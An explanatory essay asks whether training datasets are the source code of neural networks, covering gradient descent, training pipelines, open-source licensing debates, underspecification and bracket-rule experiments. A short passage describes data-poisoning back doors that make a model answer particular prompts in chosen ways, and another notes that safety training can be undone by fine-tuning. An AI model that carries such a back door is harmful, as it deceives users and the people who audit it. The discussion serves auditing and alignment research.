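# Training data as the source code of learned programs

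## How training turns data into a program

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour nobody writes line by line. Engineers write a fairly short program that lays out the network's structure, collect data, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does well on that data. The weights determine what the finished network computes. Because the data contributes so much to the result, many engineers call the dataset the network's real source code and the weights its compiled program, a comparison that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy made popular. If the comparison holds, anyone who wants to inspect, repair or audit a network should start with the dataset.

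### Source code, compiler and binary

A conventional program begins as text, such as a function that doubles a number with the line "return 2 * x". A processor executes only machine code, which is numeric instructions specific to one family of processors. A compiler therefore translates the text into machine code, and the result is called the binary. Users need only the binary to run the program, but a programmer who wants it to triple numbers changes the 2 to a 3 in the text and compiles it again.

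That habit underlies the usual definition of source code. OpenSSF's *Source code* (2025), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, defines it as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", wording taken from the GNU General Public License. This definition depends on how people use a thing, not on what it looks like. A deliberately scrambled file still compiles, but it doesn't meet the definition because nobody would choose to edit it. A dataset might meet the definition even though it contains no instructions.

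A compiler's output depends on more than the source code. The same source gives different machine code for different processors or optimisation settings. But every binary compiled from "2 * x" should double its input, because the programming language defines what that expression means, whichever compiler is used.

### One training step by hand

Now take the smallest possible learned program, a "network" with a single weight θ (theta), which multiplies its input by that weight:

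y = θx

Suppose θ starts at 0, so the program returns 0 for every input. The training data is a single example, (2, 4), which means the desired output for input 2 is 4. Training needs a measure of how wrong the program is, called the loss. A common choice is half the squared error, ½(θx − y)², where y now stands for the desired output. At θ = 0, the loss is ½(0 − 4)² = 8.

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight: it gives the rate at which the loss changes as θ increases. For this loss the gradient is (θx − y)x, which at the start comes to (0 − 4) × 2 = −8. The negative sign means that raising θ lowers the loss. A gradient step moves the weight against the slope, by an amount that a setting called the learning rate controls. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−8) = 0.8. Repeating the calculation gives:

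| Step | θ before | Prediction for x = 2 | Error | Gradient | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −2.4 | −4.8 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 2.56 | −1.44 | −2.88 | 1.568 |

Each step removes 40% of the remaining error, so after t steps θ equals 2(1 − 0.6ᵗ). After ten steps, θ is about 1.99. The example moves θ towards the rule "multiply by two" without anyone writing that rule, and the resulting program will roughly double inputs that were never in the data.

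The learned program also depends on the model's structure and the learning rate. If the data stays the same but the structure changes to y = x + θ, training again drives θ towards 2, but the program now adds two. Given the input 5, it returns 7, while the first program returns 10. If the structure stays y = θx but the learning rate is raised to 0.5, the first step overshoots to θ = 4, the second returns it to 0, and θ alternates between these two values for as long as training runs.

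Examples can also conflict. If the data contains both (2, 4) and (2, 6), and each step uses the average of the two gradients, θ settles at 2.5, a compromise that fits neither example. The value 2.5 alone doesn't show which examples produced it.

### From one weight to billions

A large language model learns by the same kind of step. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls.

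*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized model with 16 billion weights from the chip maker AMD. Each step of its first training stage used 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens. The whole stage used 7.1 trillion tokens, so it took roughly 420,000 steps. By the end, the loss had fallen to about 1.7. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, the model was giving the correct next token a probability of about 18% (as a geometric mean), out of a vocabulary of nearly 129,000 tokens.

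Researchers only partly understand what sort of program training produces. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) cites work that has located internal mechanisms for particular tasks, such as identifying which person in a sentence is the indirect object. The paper suggests that these mechanisms are unlikely to be as clean as hand-written algorithms, and that learned programs often behave like "ensembles of partial programs and heuristics".

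### The stages of training, and who picks the data

Developers train a modern language model in stages, and each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Most companies disclose little about their data. The Instella-MoE report is an exception, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account. It covers a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data along with the weights.

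Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. About 76% of Olmo 3's corpus was web pages, whose writers mostly had no thought of training a model. The institute's engineers wrote rules and built classifiers to decide which pages to keep, since no team could read them all. They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. One classifier then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics. Another, trained on a sample of instructional and conversational text as examples of good documents, scored their quality.

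Ettinger and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to set even the proportions of the mixture, rather than choosing them directly. They trained many tiny models (30 million weights each) on different mixtures, fitted a statistical model that predicts test performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted score, subject to a limit on how often any text could repeat. The final corpus contains about three times as many tokens of program code as the pool it came from, and about half of the pool's web text.

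The later stages, called post-training, shape how the model behaves as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with the responses that developers want. Other language models write many of these responses. The datasets are small enough for people to examine in part. Liu and colleagues used about 2.9 million examples, most of them from the Allen Institute's release and the rest from Nvidia's. For a final round, they also used models to do much of the selection. A judge model diagnosed the mistakes of the model in training, a larger model turned the diagnoses into search queries, and for mathematics and code these queries picked most of the examples from the pool. Training on 512,000 examples selected this way produced scores 1.5 points higher on average than training on the same number selected at random. Many developers, including both of these teams, add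 preference tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt.

Reinforcement learning works differently, because the model writes the text it learns from. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) states the objective in one line:

J(θ) = E[r(o)], with q drawn from D and o drawn from π_θ(· | q)

Here q is a prompt from a collection D, o is the output that the model with weights θ generates for it, and r(o) is the reward. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected reward. The reward may come from a second network trained on human judgements of which response is better, or from fixed rules that compare the output with a reference answer.

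Liu and colleagues trained a model using programs that check whether a response obeys instructions. At each step, the model produced eight responses to each of 64 prompts, 512 in all, and the programs scored each response from 0 to 10 according to the share of the instructions it satisfied. The update depends on how each response's score compares with the others in its group. Suppose a prompt contains two instructions, and four of the eight responses obey both while four obey only one. The scores are then 10 and 5, the mean is 7.5, and the step makes the tokens of the first four responses more likely and those of the other four less likely. If all eight score the same, the comparison provides no training signal, and the software discards the group. The engineers chose just under 30,000 prompts and wrote or adopted the checks. The model generated several hundred thousand responses over 1,400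 steps, so this stage has no fixed dataset.

### Training as a function

One line covers all of these ingredients:

weights = A(data, architecture, objective, optimiser settings, seed)

A stands for the whole training procedure. The architecture is the structure of the network (y = θx in the example above), the objective is what the procedure minimises or maximises, and the optimiser settings include the learning rate and the number of steps. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Each stage after the first starts from the previous stage's weights instead of random ones, so training a complete model is a chain of such functions.

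Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) use a notation of this kind in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. They write the trained model as A(z), where z holds whichever parts of the setup the researcher wants to vary and A includes everything else. Training is then a series of updates, each of which takes the current state and z and returns the next state. Their algorithm relies on training being a function in this sense. It discards most of the intermediate states of a training run and recomputes them when needed, which works only because a run with all its randomness fixed goes through the same states every time.

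The source-code comparison takes the data as the first argument, z, and treats the architecture, objective, optimiser settings and seed as the compiler. This choice is not mathematically necessary. Engstrom and colleagues use z for the selection of training examples in some experiments and for the learning-rate schedule in another.

One argument for treating training data as source code is based on the amount of information in a trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that most of the information in those weights has to come from the world through the data, because the code is far too short to contain it.

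Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that most current methods for making models behave as intended work by shaping the training data "so as to indirectly program model behaviour". The Instella-MoE team also used data to shape ordinary skills. After a stage that taught the model to handle long documents, they trained copies of it on four different data mixtures. On a test of school mathematics, the model scored 64.5 after a broad, general mixture and 81.5 after the one they adopted, which contained more mathematics and code.

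Lillicrap and Kording think that people understand the short recipe much better than the data, which nobody can take in as a whole, and that knowing the recipe allows useful interventions. If source code is the form that people prefer to modify, the recipe could also be called source code, which is a reason to doubt that the data alone should be.

### Five things programmers expect of source code

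Programmers rely on source code for five things, and these are the tests applied below to training data.

1. The source fixes the program. The strictest version of this appears in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, from a project that promotes verifiable software: given the same source code, build environment and build instructions, any party can recreate the binary bit for bit. Note that the environment and the instructions are in the definition too. Source code never fixed a binary unaided, though it does fix what the binary is supposed to do.

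2. Programmers can trace a fault to a place in the source. If the doubling function returns 6 for the input 2, a debugger can step through the execution and stop at the line where someone typed a 3.

3. People can read it. A reviewer who knows the language can work out from "return 2 * x" what the function will do with an input that nobody has tried. For a large program this is slow and error-prone, but the text still supports that kind of reasoning.

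4. A local edit repairs a fault. The programmer changes the 3 to a 2, compiles again, and the function doubles. Edits to large programs often break something elsewhere, so the realistic expectation is a repair whose side effects the programmer can look for, starting with the code that calls the altered function.

5. Developers can establish its history. Version-control systems record who changed which line and when, and which binary came from which version. Where a build is reproducible, an outsider can check the last of these claims by compiling the source again and comparing the result with the published binary.

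## Three views of what counts as the source code

People who agree on how neural networks are trained still disagree about which ingredient of training to apply these five tests to. Many engineers choose the dataset. Others argue that the weights matter as much, because developers usually change a model by training its existing weights further. Some researchers describe training as closer to chemistry or the growth of a brain, in which case nothing quite counts as source code.

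### The dataset is the source

Andrej Karpathy gave this view its best-known form in *Software 2.0* (2017), an essay he wrote while leading AI at Tesla. He pictures all possible programs as points in a space. A conventional programmer picks out one point by writing every line. A neural-network developer instead states a goal, such as matching a set of examples, and writes a skeleton of the program (the architecture). The skeleton narrows the space to programs that some setting of the weights can produce, and the optimiser searches those for one that works. In the one-weight example above, the skeleton y = θx left only programs that multiply by a constant, and the example (2, 4) picked out doubling.

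Karpathy writes that the source code is usually the dataset together with the architecture, and that training compiles it into the binary, which is the finished network. The popular slogan leaves out the architecture. He emphasises the data because architectures and training software were becoming a standard commodity, so developers spent most of their effort on collecting, cleaning and labelling data. He saw teams splitting into "2.0 programmers", who edit and grow the datasets, and a few conventional programmers, who maintain the tools around them. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017), a news digest from that November, quotes a stronger claim from the essay, that many of tomorrow's programmers don't maintain complex software at all and work on data instead.

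Debugging also changes. When a network fails on a rare kind of input, Karpathy writes, developers add labelled examples of that kind instead of writing code for the exception. To support this work, he imagines an editor that shows people the images the network fits worst, since some of these will have wrong labels. He also imagines a version of GitHub, the site where programmers share and track code, in which each recorded change adds or corrects labels.

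The comparison works best for the kind of data he had in mind. A labelled photograph, like (2, 4), gives the output the program should produce for a given input, so it resembles a small piece of specification. A web page in a pretraining corpus specifies only which words came next on that page, not how an assistant should answer a question.

Some of the essay's examples also involve editing something other than data. To make a network run twice as fast, Karpathy suggests removing half of its channels (the parallel streams of numbers inside it) and retraining, which changes the architecture but not the dataset. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its developers supplied the rules and a definition of winning, but no collection of games.

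Vicki Boykis's *Data ex machina* replied to the essay soon after it appeared, drawing on her work as a data analyst. She lists six steps in building a network: collecting data, cleaning it, selecting features (choosing which properties of the input the network receives), designing the network, training it and evaluating it. She thinks the computer can take over only the design and the training, and that the other four steps need ordinary code and people who can judge whether the data is valid and what the results mean. She also doubts that developers can manage by adjusting data alone, and asks what they will do when nobody understands why a network can't tell a red traffic light from a green one.

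Karpathy had already accepted that conventional programmers would maintain the tools, so he and Boykis disagree partly about how much of the work is conventional programming. The Olmo 3 corpus supports Boykis's view, because much of what its engineers edited was code that selects web pages and sets their proportions. If source code is whatever people prefer to modify, that code is arguably part of it.

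Karpathy's wording has varied. In the version Boykis quotes, the developer specifies "constraints" on the program's behaviour, while in the current text the developer specifies a "goal". Karpathy also calls the weights "code", which the optimiser writes. Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, the abstract of a talk, describes curated datasets as things that "indirectly influence the code", which is a weaker claim than calling the dataset the source code.

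In a 2025 talk, summarised in *Karpathy* (Trencseni, 2025), he described "Software 3.0", in which people program a trained language model in English and the prompt becomes the source code. This is consistent with his earlier essay, since the model still gets its weights from training, but it means that most users who want different behaviour change the prompt rather than the data or the weights. In a later interview, according to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he argued that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results can be checked reliably, because the checks give training a clearer reward. When a developer writes such a check as a program, as the Instella-MoE team did for obeying instructions, ordinary code again determines what the network learns.

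Karpathy's case concerns how developers spend their time, while James Betker's *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023) makes a claim about the finished networks. Betker, who worked at OpenAI, had trained many generative models. He writes that nearly every model converges to the same point when given the same dataset, enough weights and enough training time. He found that image generators with very different designs made the same images, even though some start from random noise and clean it up in steps while others produce an image piece by piece. He concludes that a model's behaviour depends on the dataset and "nothing else". On his account, names like ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets, and everything else is a means of using computing power to approximate them.

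If Betker is right, the architecture and the optimiser behave like compilers, since good compilers for a language should all turn the same source code into binaries that do the same thing. But his short post reports his experience without measurements, so readers can't tell how closely the models' behaviour matches. It also concerns what models produce when they imitate their training data. The doubling program and the add-two program from the earlier example would also seem to have converged if they were tested only on the input 2. Betker's claim is therefore most plausible for inputs that the data covers densely, and it needs separate evidence for other inputs.

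Others reach the same view without relying on convergence. In a reader comment on the Linux news site LWN, *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, mirabilos (2025) compares generative AI to a compiler because it runs on a deterministic machine. Even the random numbers count as an input, on this view, so the output is a mechanical transformation of the inputs. The comment is about copyright, but the same reasoning supports treating training as compilation. However, it applies equally to every other input to training, including the architecture and the seed. Determinism shows that all the inputs together fix the weights, but it gives no reason to single out the data as the source code.

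### The weights matter as much

Free-software licences define source code as the form people prefer to edit, and by that definition there is a strong case for the weights. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to write discharge letters in its own format. Its engineers would fine-tune an existing model on a collection of letters. If they had only the training corpus, they would first have to repeat all of pretraining. The original developers also start each later stage of training from existing weights. By contrast, a programmer who has the line "return 2 * x" would rarely choose to edit the machine code compiled from it.

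This argument has a limit, though, because the hospital's engineers express the change as new examples and the optimiser adjusts the weights, so nobody edits them by hand. The engineers prefer to work with the existing weights and new data together, and they don't use the original corpus.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. Version 1.0 requires an open-source AI system to come with the preferred form for modifying it, which OSI divides into code, parameters and "data information". The code covers data processing, training and running the system, including the settings. The parameters are the weights, perhaps with copies saved partway through training. Data information describes the data, but developers need not publish the data itself. They must explain where all of it came from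 and how they selected, labelled and filtered it, in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". They must also list the data that other people can download or buy, and say where to get it.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) explains the choice in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, which calls it a misunderstanding to equate training data with source code. People can write and read the source code of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and anyone can reliably rebuild the binary from it. A large language model instead acquires its abilities during training, often in ways that nobody can predict or explain, and even its creators struggle to repeat the process. OSI also cites volunteers who analysed existing systems while it was drafting the definition. They thought that the code for training and data processing mattered more for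 modifying a system than access to the data did.

OSI's other reason is legal. Hospitals can't publish patient records, some laws allow developers to train on a text but not to share it, and what counts as public domain varies by country. OSI expects that requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. With a detailed description of the data, another hospital could at least assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

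The legal reason explains why a developer might withhold data, but it doesn't affect whether the data is the source. A company that can't lawfully publish part of its code still has source code. *Back to basics* (pabs, 2025), another LWN comment, claims that developers usually withhold training data because of legal obstacles, which would make withholding it poor evidence of what they prefer to edit.

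OSI also gives data more weight than its denial suggests. Its answers include "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form for modifying a system, though the definition asks only for a description and lists. OSI also disagrees with Karpathy about whether training code is standardised. The older definition of open-source software didn't require developers to publish their compilers, since compilers were standard products. OSI requires the training code because, it says, that code is not standardised. The elaborate data selection behind Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE suggests that OSI is right, at least for language models.

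OSI volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms. So publishing weights alone is not enough for OSI either, even though it gives them the same standing as the code.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GNU licence from which the test comes, wants the training data itself. Its *Free Software Supporter* (2024) announced a working group on the question and a preliminary statement. FOSS Force, a news site, quotes the FSF's view that a machine-learning application isn't free unless all of its training data and the related scripts are. But the FSF doesn't call the data source code. In slides for a talk at FOSDEM, a free-software conference, it says that the parts of a machine-learning application that aren't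 software have no equivalent of source code. It wants the data because users can't otherwise study, modify and share an application "to the fullest extent possible", a reason quoted in *Re: withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), a message to a Debian mailing list.

Debian is a volunteer project that produces a free operating system. In April 2025 Mo Zhou proposed, in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), that a model released without its original training data or program should fail the project's free-software guidelines, even under a free licence. The proposal would have kept such models out of "main", the section of Debian's archive for software that meets the guidelines. An appendix notes that these models might still satisfy OSI's definition. Eight other developers seconded the proposal, but Zhou withdrew it in May, before any vote.

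*Re: Proposal* (2025), another message to the list, makes the case for data at length. The writer accepts that weights are enough for some modifications but doubts that they are enough for all. More importantly, the writer also wants people to be able to audit source code and learn from it how the software was built. The main example is back doors. Someone who controls a small part of the training data can make a model respond in a chosen way to particular prompts, and a company could use the same method to make its model praise its products. People with the data could look for the responsible examples, remove them and, for smaller models, train again, whereas people with only the weights would have to reverse-engineer the network. The writer is confident that somebody will build tools for searching the data, but such tools may not work.

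In the same message, the writer also disagrees with OSI about data that nobody may share. The writer thinks that training a network to recognise cats is probably a fair use of copyrighted photographs. But if Debian can't redistribute the photographs, the network has no source that Debian can ship, and the writer would class it as proprietary. OSI wants outsiders to have the same ability to modify a system as its original developers. The Debian writer doesn't consider this enough, because a model whose developers deleted their data would meet that standard and still have no source.

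Participants in OSI's own forum split along similar lines. The thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* opens with the complaint that most of the work on many closed models seems to go into a dataset that outsiders can't see and therefore can't contribute to. The complaint applies Karpathy's observation about developers' time to licensing. A contributor to another thread, *Training data access*, denies that a trained model is even analogous to a binary, because the model's operations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the training data. But the same is true of machine code, since a processor can run a binary without the source. People want the source because they can't tell from a list of exact operations what the program is for.

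The dispute was still open in 2026. OSI continued to present version 1.0 as its stable definition. In April, as Slashdot reported, the FSF criticised licences that forbid harmful uses of AI. It also said that to control machine learning, users need the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and the software's source code. The FSF therefore agrees with OSI that users need the weights, and the two differ mainly over the data. Debian voted in August on a different question, contributors' use of AI tools. The winning option in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits that use, and it contains no rule on whether a model can enter the archive without its training data.

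### Nothing is the source

OSI's statement that nobody programs a language model in the usual sense suggests a more radical view, in which data limits what training can produce, but nobody chooses how the network's inner workings emerge within those limits.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues supply much of the argument that a network has no source, though they don't say so themselves. In their account, the training data determines the loss for every possible setting of the weights. The resulting loss landscape guides the optimiser, which produces some internal structure in the network, and that structure determines how the network behaves on new inputs. Developers control the data and can test the behaviour, but they understand little of what happens in between. A compiler also works in stages, but its designers built each one to preserve the meaning of the source.

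The paper compares AI engineering to industrial chemistry. AI engineers control the data, the architecture and the optimisation, much as chemical engineers control the reactants, the catalysts and the conditions. Both can predict something about the result. AI engineers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, to estimate the loss of a larger one. But chemical engineers know the properties of their product in advance, while a developer who correctly predicts a model's loss still doesn't know what the model will be able to do. One reason is that many different settings of the weights can fit the same data equally well.

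Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues then apply this to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. They claim that developers program models indirectly, through the data, whether they use fine-tuning on instructions, reinforcement learning from human preferences, or Constitutional AI. In Constitutional AI, developers write down principles and a model uses them to judge and revise answers, so the principles affect the weights only through the resulting examples and judgements.

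Results so far support both halves of the phrase "indirectly program". The paper acknowledges that such methods turn a predictor of text into an assistant surprisingly well, which supports the view that the dataset is a means of control. But it cites experiments in which other researchers easily undid a model's safety training with more fine-tuning, as evidence that the original training had made only shallow changes. A programmer who adds a function to a conventional program doesn't expect to erase existing ones. The comparison with source code fits reinforcement learning even less well, because reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset.

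Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hope that this situation is temporary. They want researchers to learn to read networks, by finding out what their internal structures do, and to write them, by working out which patterns in the data produce which structures. They call the second project "patterning" and expect it to move developers gradually from indirect to direct programming. If it succeeded, a dataset might become much closer to source code.

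The paper also considers two objections. The first is that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for most progress in machine learning. The paper answers with the history of steam engines, which people built without a theory of heat until higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents. The second is that the relation between data and structure may be too complicated for anyone to understand. The paper replies more tentatively that researchers have found some interpretable structure in large models, but it concedes that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

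Lillicrap and Kording argue that we should expect that difficulty when a program has no short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparable list of rules for Go, despite a long tradition of instructional books. Recognising objects seems to be more like Go. As of 2019, when they wrote, researchers had trouble shrinking networks for classifying photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the shrunken networks by reading those numbers.

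Lillicrap and Kording think that trained networks are hard to summarise because the world they learn about is full of facts that no general rule implies. People know that balloons consist of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. A program that has learned about balloons has to store such facts, along with those about thousands of other kinds of object. Any description short enough to read would leave out most of what makes the network work. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable. The facts in a network are not interchangeable, so Lillicrap and Kording doubt that scientists will find a similarly compact summary of it.

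The same difficulty applies to the dataset, so people can understand only the short recipe. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that brains are similar. A genome of at most six billion bits sets up the anatomy and the rules of learning, and experience supplies the rest. They therefore advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

On this account, the dataset holds most of the information and the recipe is the part that people can read, whereas in an ordinary program a single text holds the information and is readable. The account's view of the weights now looks less accurate, because developers routinely adapt finished language models to new tasks, often without access to the original recipe. Lillicrap and Kording wrote that a finished network's architecture and weights are of little use except for the task it already performs, and that the recipe is far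 more useful to anyone who wants to change the network.

Another difference is that a network's weights have no author. Petricek (2020) points out in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming* that somebody once knew why each line and constant of an ordinary program was there, even if that person has since left. Explaining one weight in a network would require going back through the whole learning process.

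### Where the views disagree about facts

Petricek suggests comparing kinds of program by what people can do with them. A conventional program and a neural network look much alike when they run, and the differences appear when people try to build, understand or verify them. Taken in that spirit, the disagreement about the word "source" comes down to questions that experiments can address:

- Do networks with different architectures and seeds, trained on the same data, also behave alike on inputs unlike that data?
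- Can investigators find the training examples that caused a particular behaviour?
- Can people who read the data predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried?
- Does changing the data and retraining repair faults that further training of the finished weights would leave in place?

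## Whether the data fixes which program is learned

As the one-weight example showed, doubling and adding two both fit the data (2, 4). A larger dataset rules out more programs, but a network with billions of weights can represent so many that a lot of them usually still fit the data.

When the data doesn't fix which program is learned, researchers call the training procedure underspecified, often citing *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. Developers normally test networks on such examples, so the usual test doesn't distinguish these networks, though they may behave very differently on inputs from elsewhere.

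D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a more familiar failure. In one set of photographs of skin lesions, doctors had drawn ink marks around the lesions they judged cancerous, and a network learned to rely on the ink. Because the ink helped predict the labels, any network that fitted this data well should have had the same fault. With underspecification, networks trained identically except for the seed should instead have different faults. D'Amour and colleagues tested this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records by varying arbitrary choices such as the seed. In every field, they found networks with equivalent ordinary scores but different results on stress tests, which are inputs chosen to probe one particular ability.

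Conventional source code sometimes does not fully determine a program's behaviour either. The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, so two correct compilers can turn the same code into programs that behave differently. Programmers can look up these operations in the standard, and they treat code that relies on them as faulty, but there is no such standard for a training dataset.

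### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, designed a task whose training data fits two rules, so a network could learn either one. The network reads a string of up to 40 round brackets and answers true or false. The equal-count rule accepts any string with as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

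Both rules are easy to check with a running count that rises by one at each opening bracket and falls by one at each closing bracket. A string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets if the count ends at zero. It is properly nested if the count also never drops below zero.

| String | Running count | Equal counts? | Properly nested? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes | Training example, labelled true |
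| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | No | No | Training example, labelled false |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | Yes | No | Left out of training |

Every training string satisfies both rules or neither, so a network can classify all of them correctly using either rule. The researchers kept 1,000 strings of the third type for testing. A network that has learned nesting rejects all of these, while one that has learned equal counts accepts them. The out-of-distribution accuracy is the share that the network rejects, so a score near 1 indicates nesting and a score near 0 indicates equal counts.

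Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They varied the number of layers, the starting weights, the order of the examples and the strength of weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds in the training data. On the kinds left out of training, their answers formed separate clusters around the two rules. The training examples were the same throughout, so the choice of rule depended on these other factors, which the source-code comparison treats as the compiler. One-layer networks never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the random seed.

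Some one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, accepted an unfamiliar string whenever it began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks relied on the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on the kinds of string in the training data.

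The same split appeared when 79 networks learned to turn English statements into questions. For "The boy who has left can sing", moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front gives "Can the boy who has left sing?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Has the boy who left can sing?" For each training sentence, both rules produce the same question. Some networks learned to move the main auxiliary and others to move the first.

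In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained another 100 networks on the original bracket data, one for each combination of ten seeds and ten orderings of the examples. Most learned to check for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while some learned to check nesting. The mean out-of-distribution accuracy across the 100 networks was 0.310.

### Why training might prefer one rule

Wang and Murfet explain the preference with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. The theory provides a measure of how tightly the data constrains the weights near a given solution.

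Take all the settings near a solution whose loss is within a small amount ε (epsilon) of the solution's own, and call their volume vol(ε). Then halve ε and see how much the volume shrinks. The local learning coefficient, λ (lambda), is

λ = −log₂( vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ), in the limit as ε approaches zero

For the program y = θx and the example (2, 4), the loss grows with the square of the distance between θ and 2. Halving ε therefore divides the range of acceptable weights by √2, and λ is ½. If the loss grew with the fourth power of the distance, the valley would be flatter at the bottom, so halving ε would divide the range only by the fourth root of 2, and λ would be ¼. A low λ means the weights can vary a lot without much effect on the loss, and such a solution counts as simpler under the theory.

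The theory's main results concern Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. A Bayesian learner begins with a probability for every setting of the weights and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting predicts the data. The resulting probabilities are called the posterior. Let U be the region around one solution and V the region around another. After n examples, leaving out some smaller terms,

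log( p(U) / p(V) ) ≈ n × (L(V) − L(U)) + (λ(V) − λ(U)) × log n

Here L is the average loss at each solution. The log-odds in favour of U are its advantage in loss multiplied by n, plus its advantage in simplicity multiplied by log n. Both bracket rules fit the data perfectly, so the loss term is zero and the rule with the lower coefficient has the higher posterior probability. The bracket dataset has 200,000 strings, so if one rule's coefficient were lower by only ½, the odds in its favour would be about 450 to 1.

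Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that the posterior can favour the simpler of two solutions even when the data favours the other. Suppose V fits better, with a loss lower by 0.001, but U is simpler, with a coefficient lower by 5. After 10,000 examples, the simplicity term favours U by 46 and the loss term favours V by 10, so the posterior favours U. After 100,000 examples, the simplicity term favours U by 58 and the loss term favours V by 100, so the posterior favours V. They worry that training might settle on a simple but misaligned solution like U, even though the full data favours the intended one.

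All this applies to real networks only if gradient descent tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet cite some theoretical and experimental support for this, but they call it a hypothesis. The bracket results are also a reason for caution. Unless the two rules have almost equal coefficients, the formula predicts a much more lopsided split than they observed on the original data. It may be better at predicting which way a change in the data will push training than how many networks will learn each rule.

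### Choosing data to select a rule

The local learning coefficient depends on the data as well as the weights, so a developer can in principle change the data to make an unwanted solution less favoured. Wang and Murfet call this general approach patterning. They start by measuring susceptibilities, which are the rates at which some property of the network changes as one kind of training example gets more weight. In the brackets example, the property is the local learning coefficient at each of the two solutions.

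The susceptibilities form a table χ (chi) with a row for each rule and a column for each string. If dh is a small change in the weights given to the strings and dμ is the resulting change in the two coefficients, then

dμ = χ dh

Wang and Murfet turn this relation around. They choose the change they want in the coefficients, such as lower for nesting and higher for equal counts, and solve for the change in the data. Many solutions exist because there are far more strings than rules. A standard operation called the pseudoinverse, written χ†, picks the smallest one:

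dh = χ† dμ

If the two rows of the table are uncorrelated and equally large, then to favour nesting, each string's weight should change in proportion to its susceptibility at the equal-count solution minus its susceptibility at the nesting solution. Reversing the signs of these changes favours equal counts.

The researchers measured susceptibilities for 1,024 strings, using 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The strings with the largest differences included two recognisable types:

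- "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. These should make nesting less favoured.
- "Almost equal" strings miss equal counts by two, and their running count spends at least as much time below zero as above it, as in `))()`. These should make equal counts less favoured.

Wang and Murfet generated between 18,000 and 19,000 strings of each type. They then made two modified datasets by replacing ordinary false strings with several copies of each new string. The new strings break both rules and are labelled false, so both rules still fit all of the data. The researchers trained 100 networks on each dataset.

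| Training data | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

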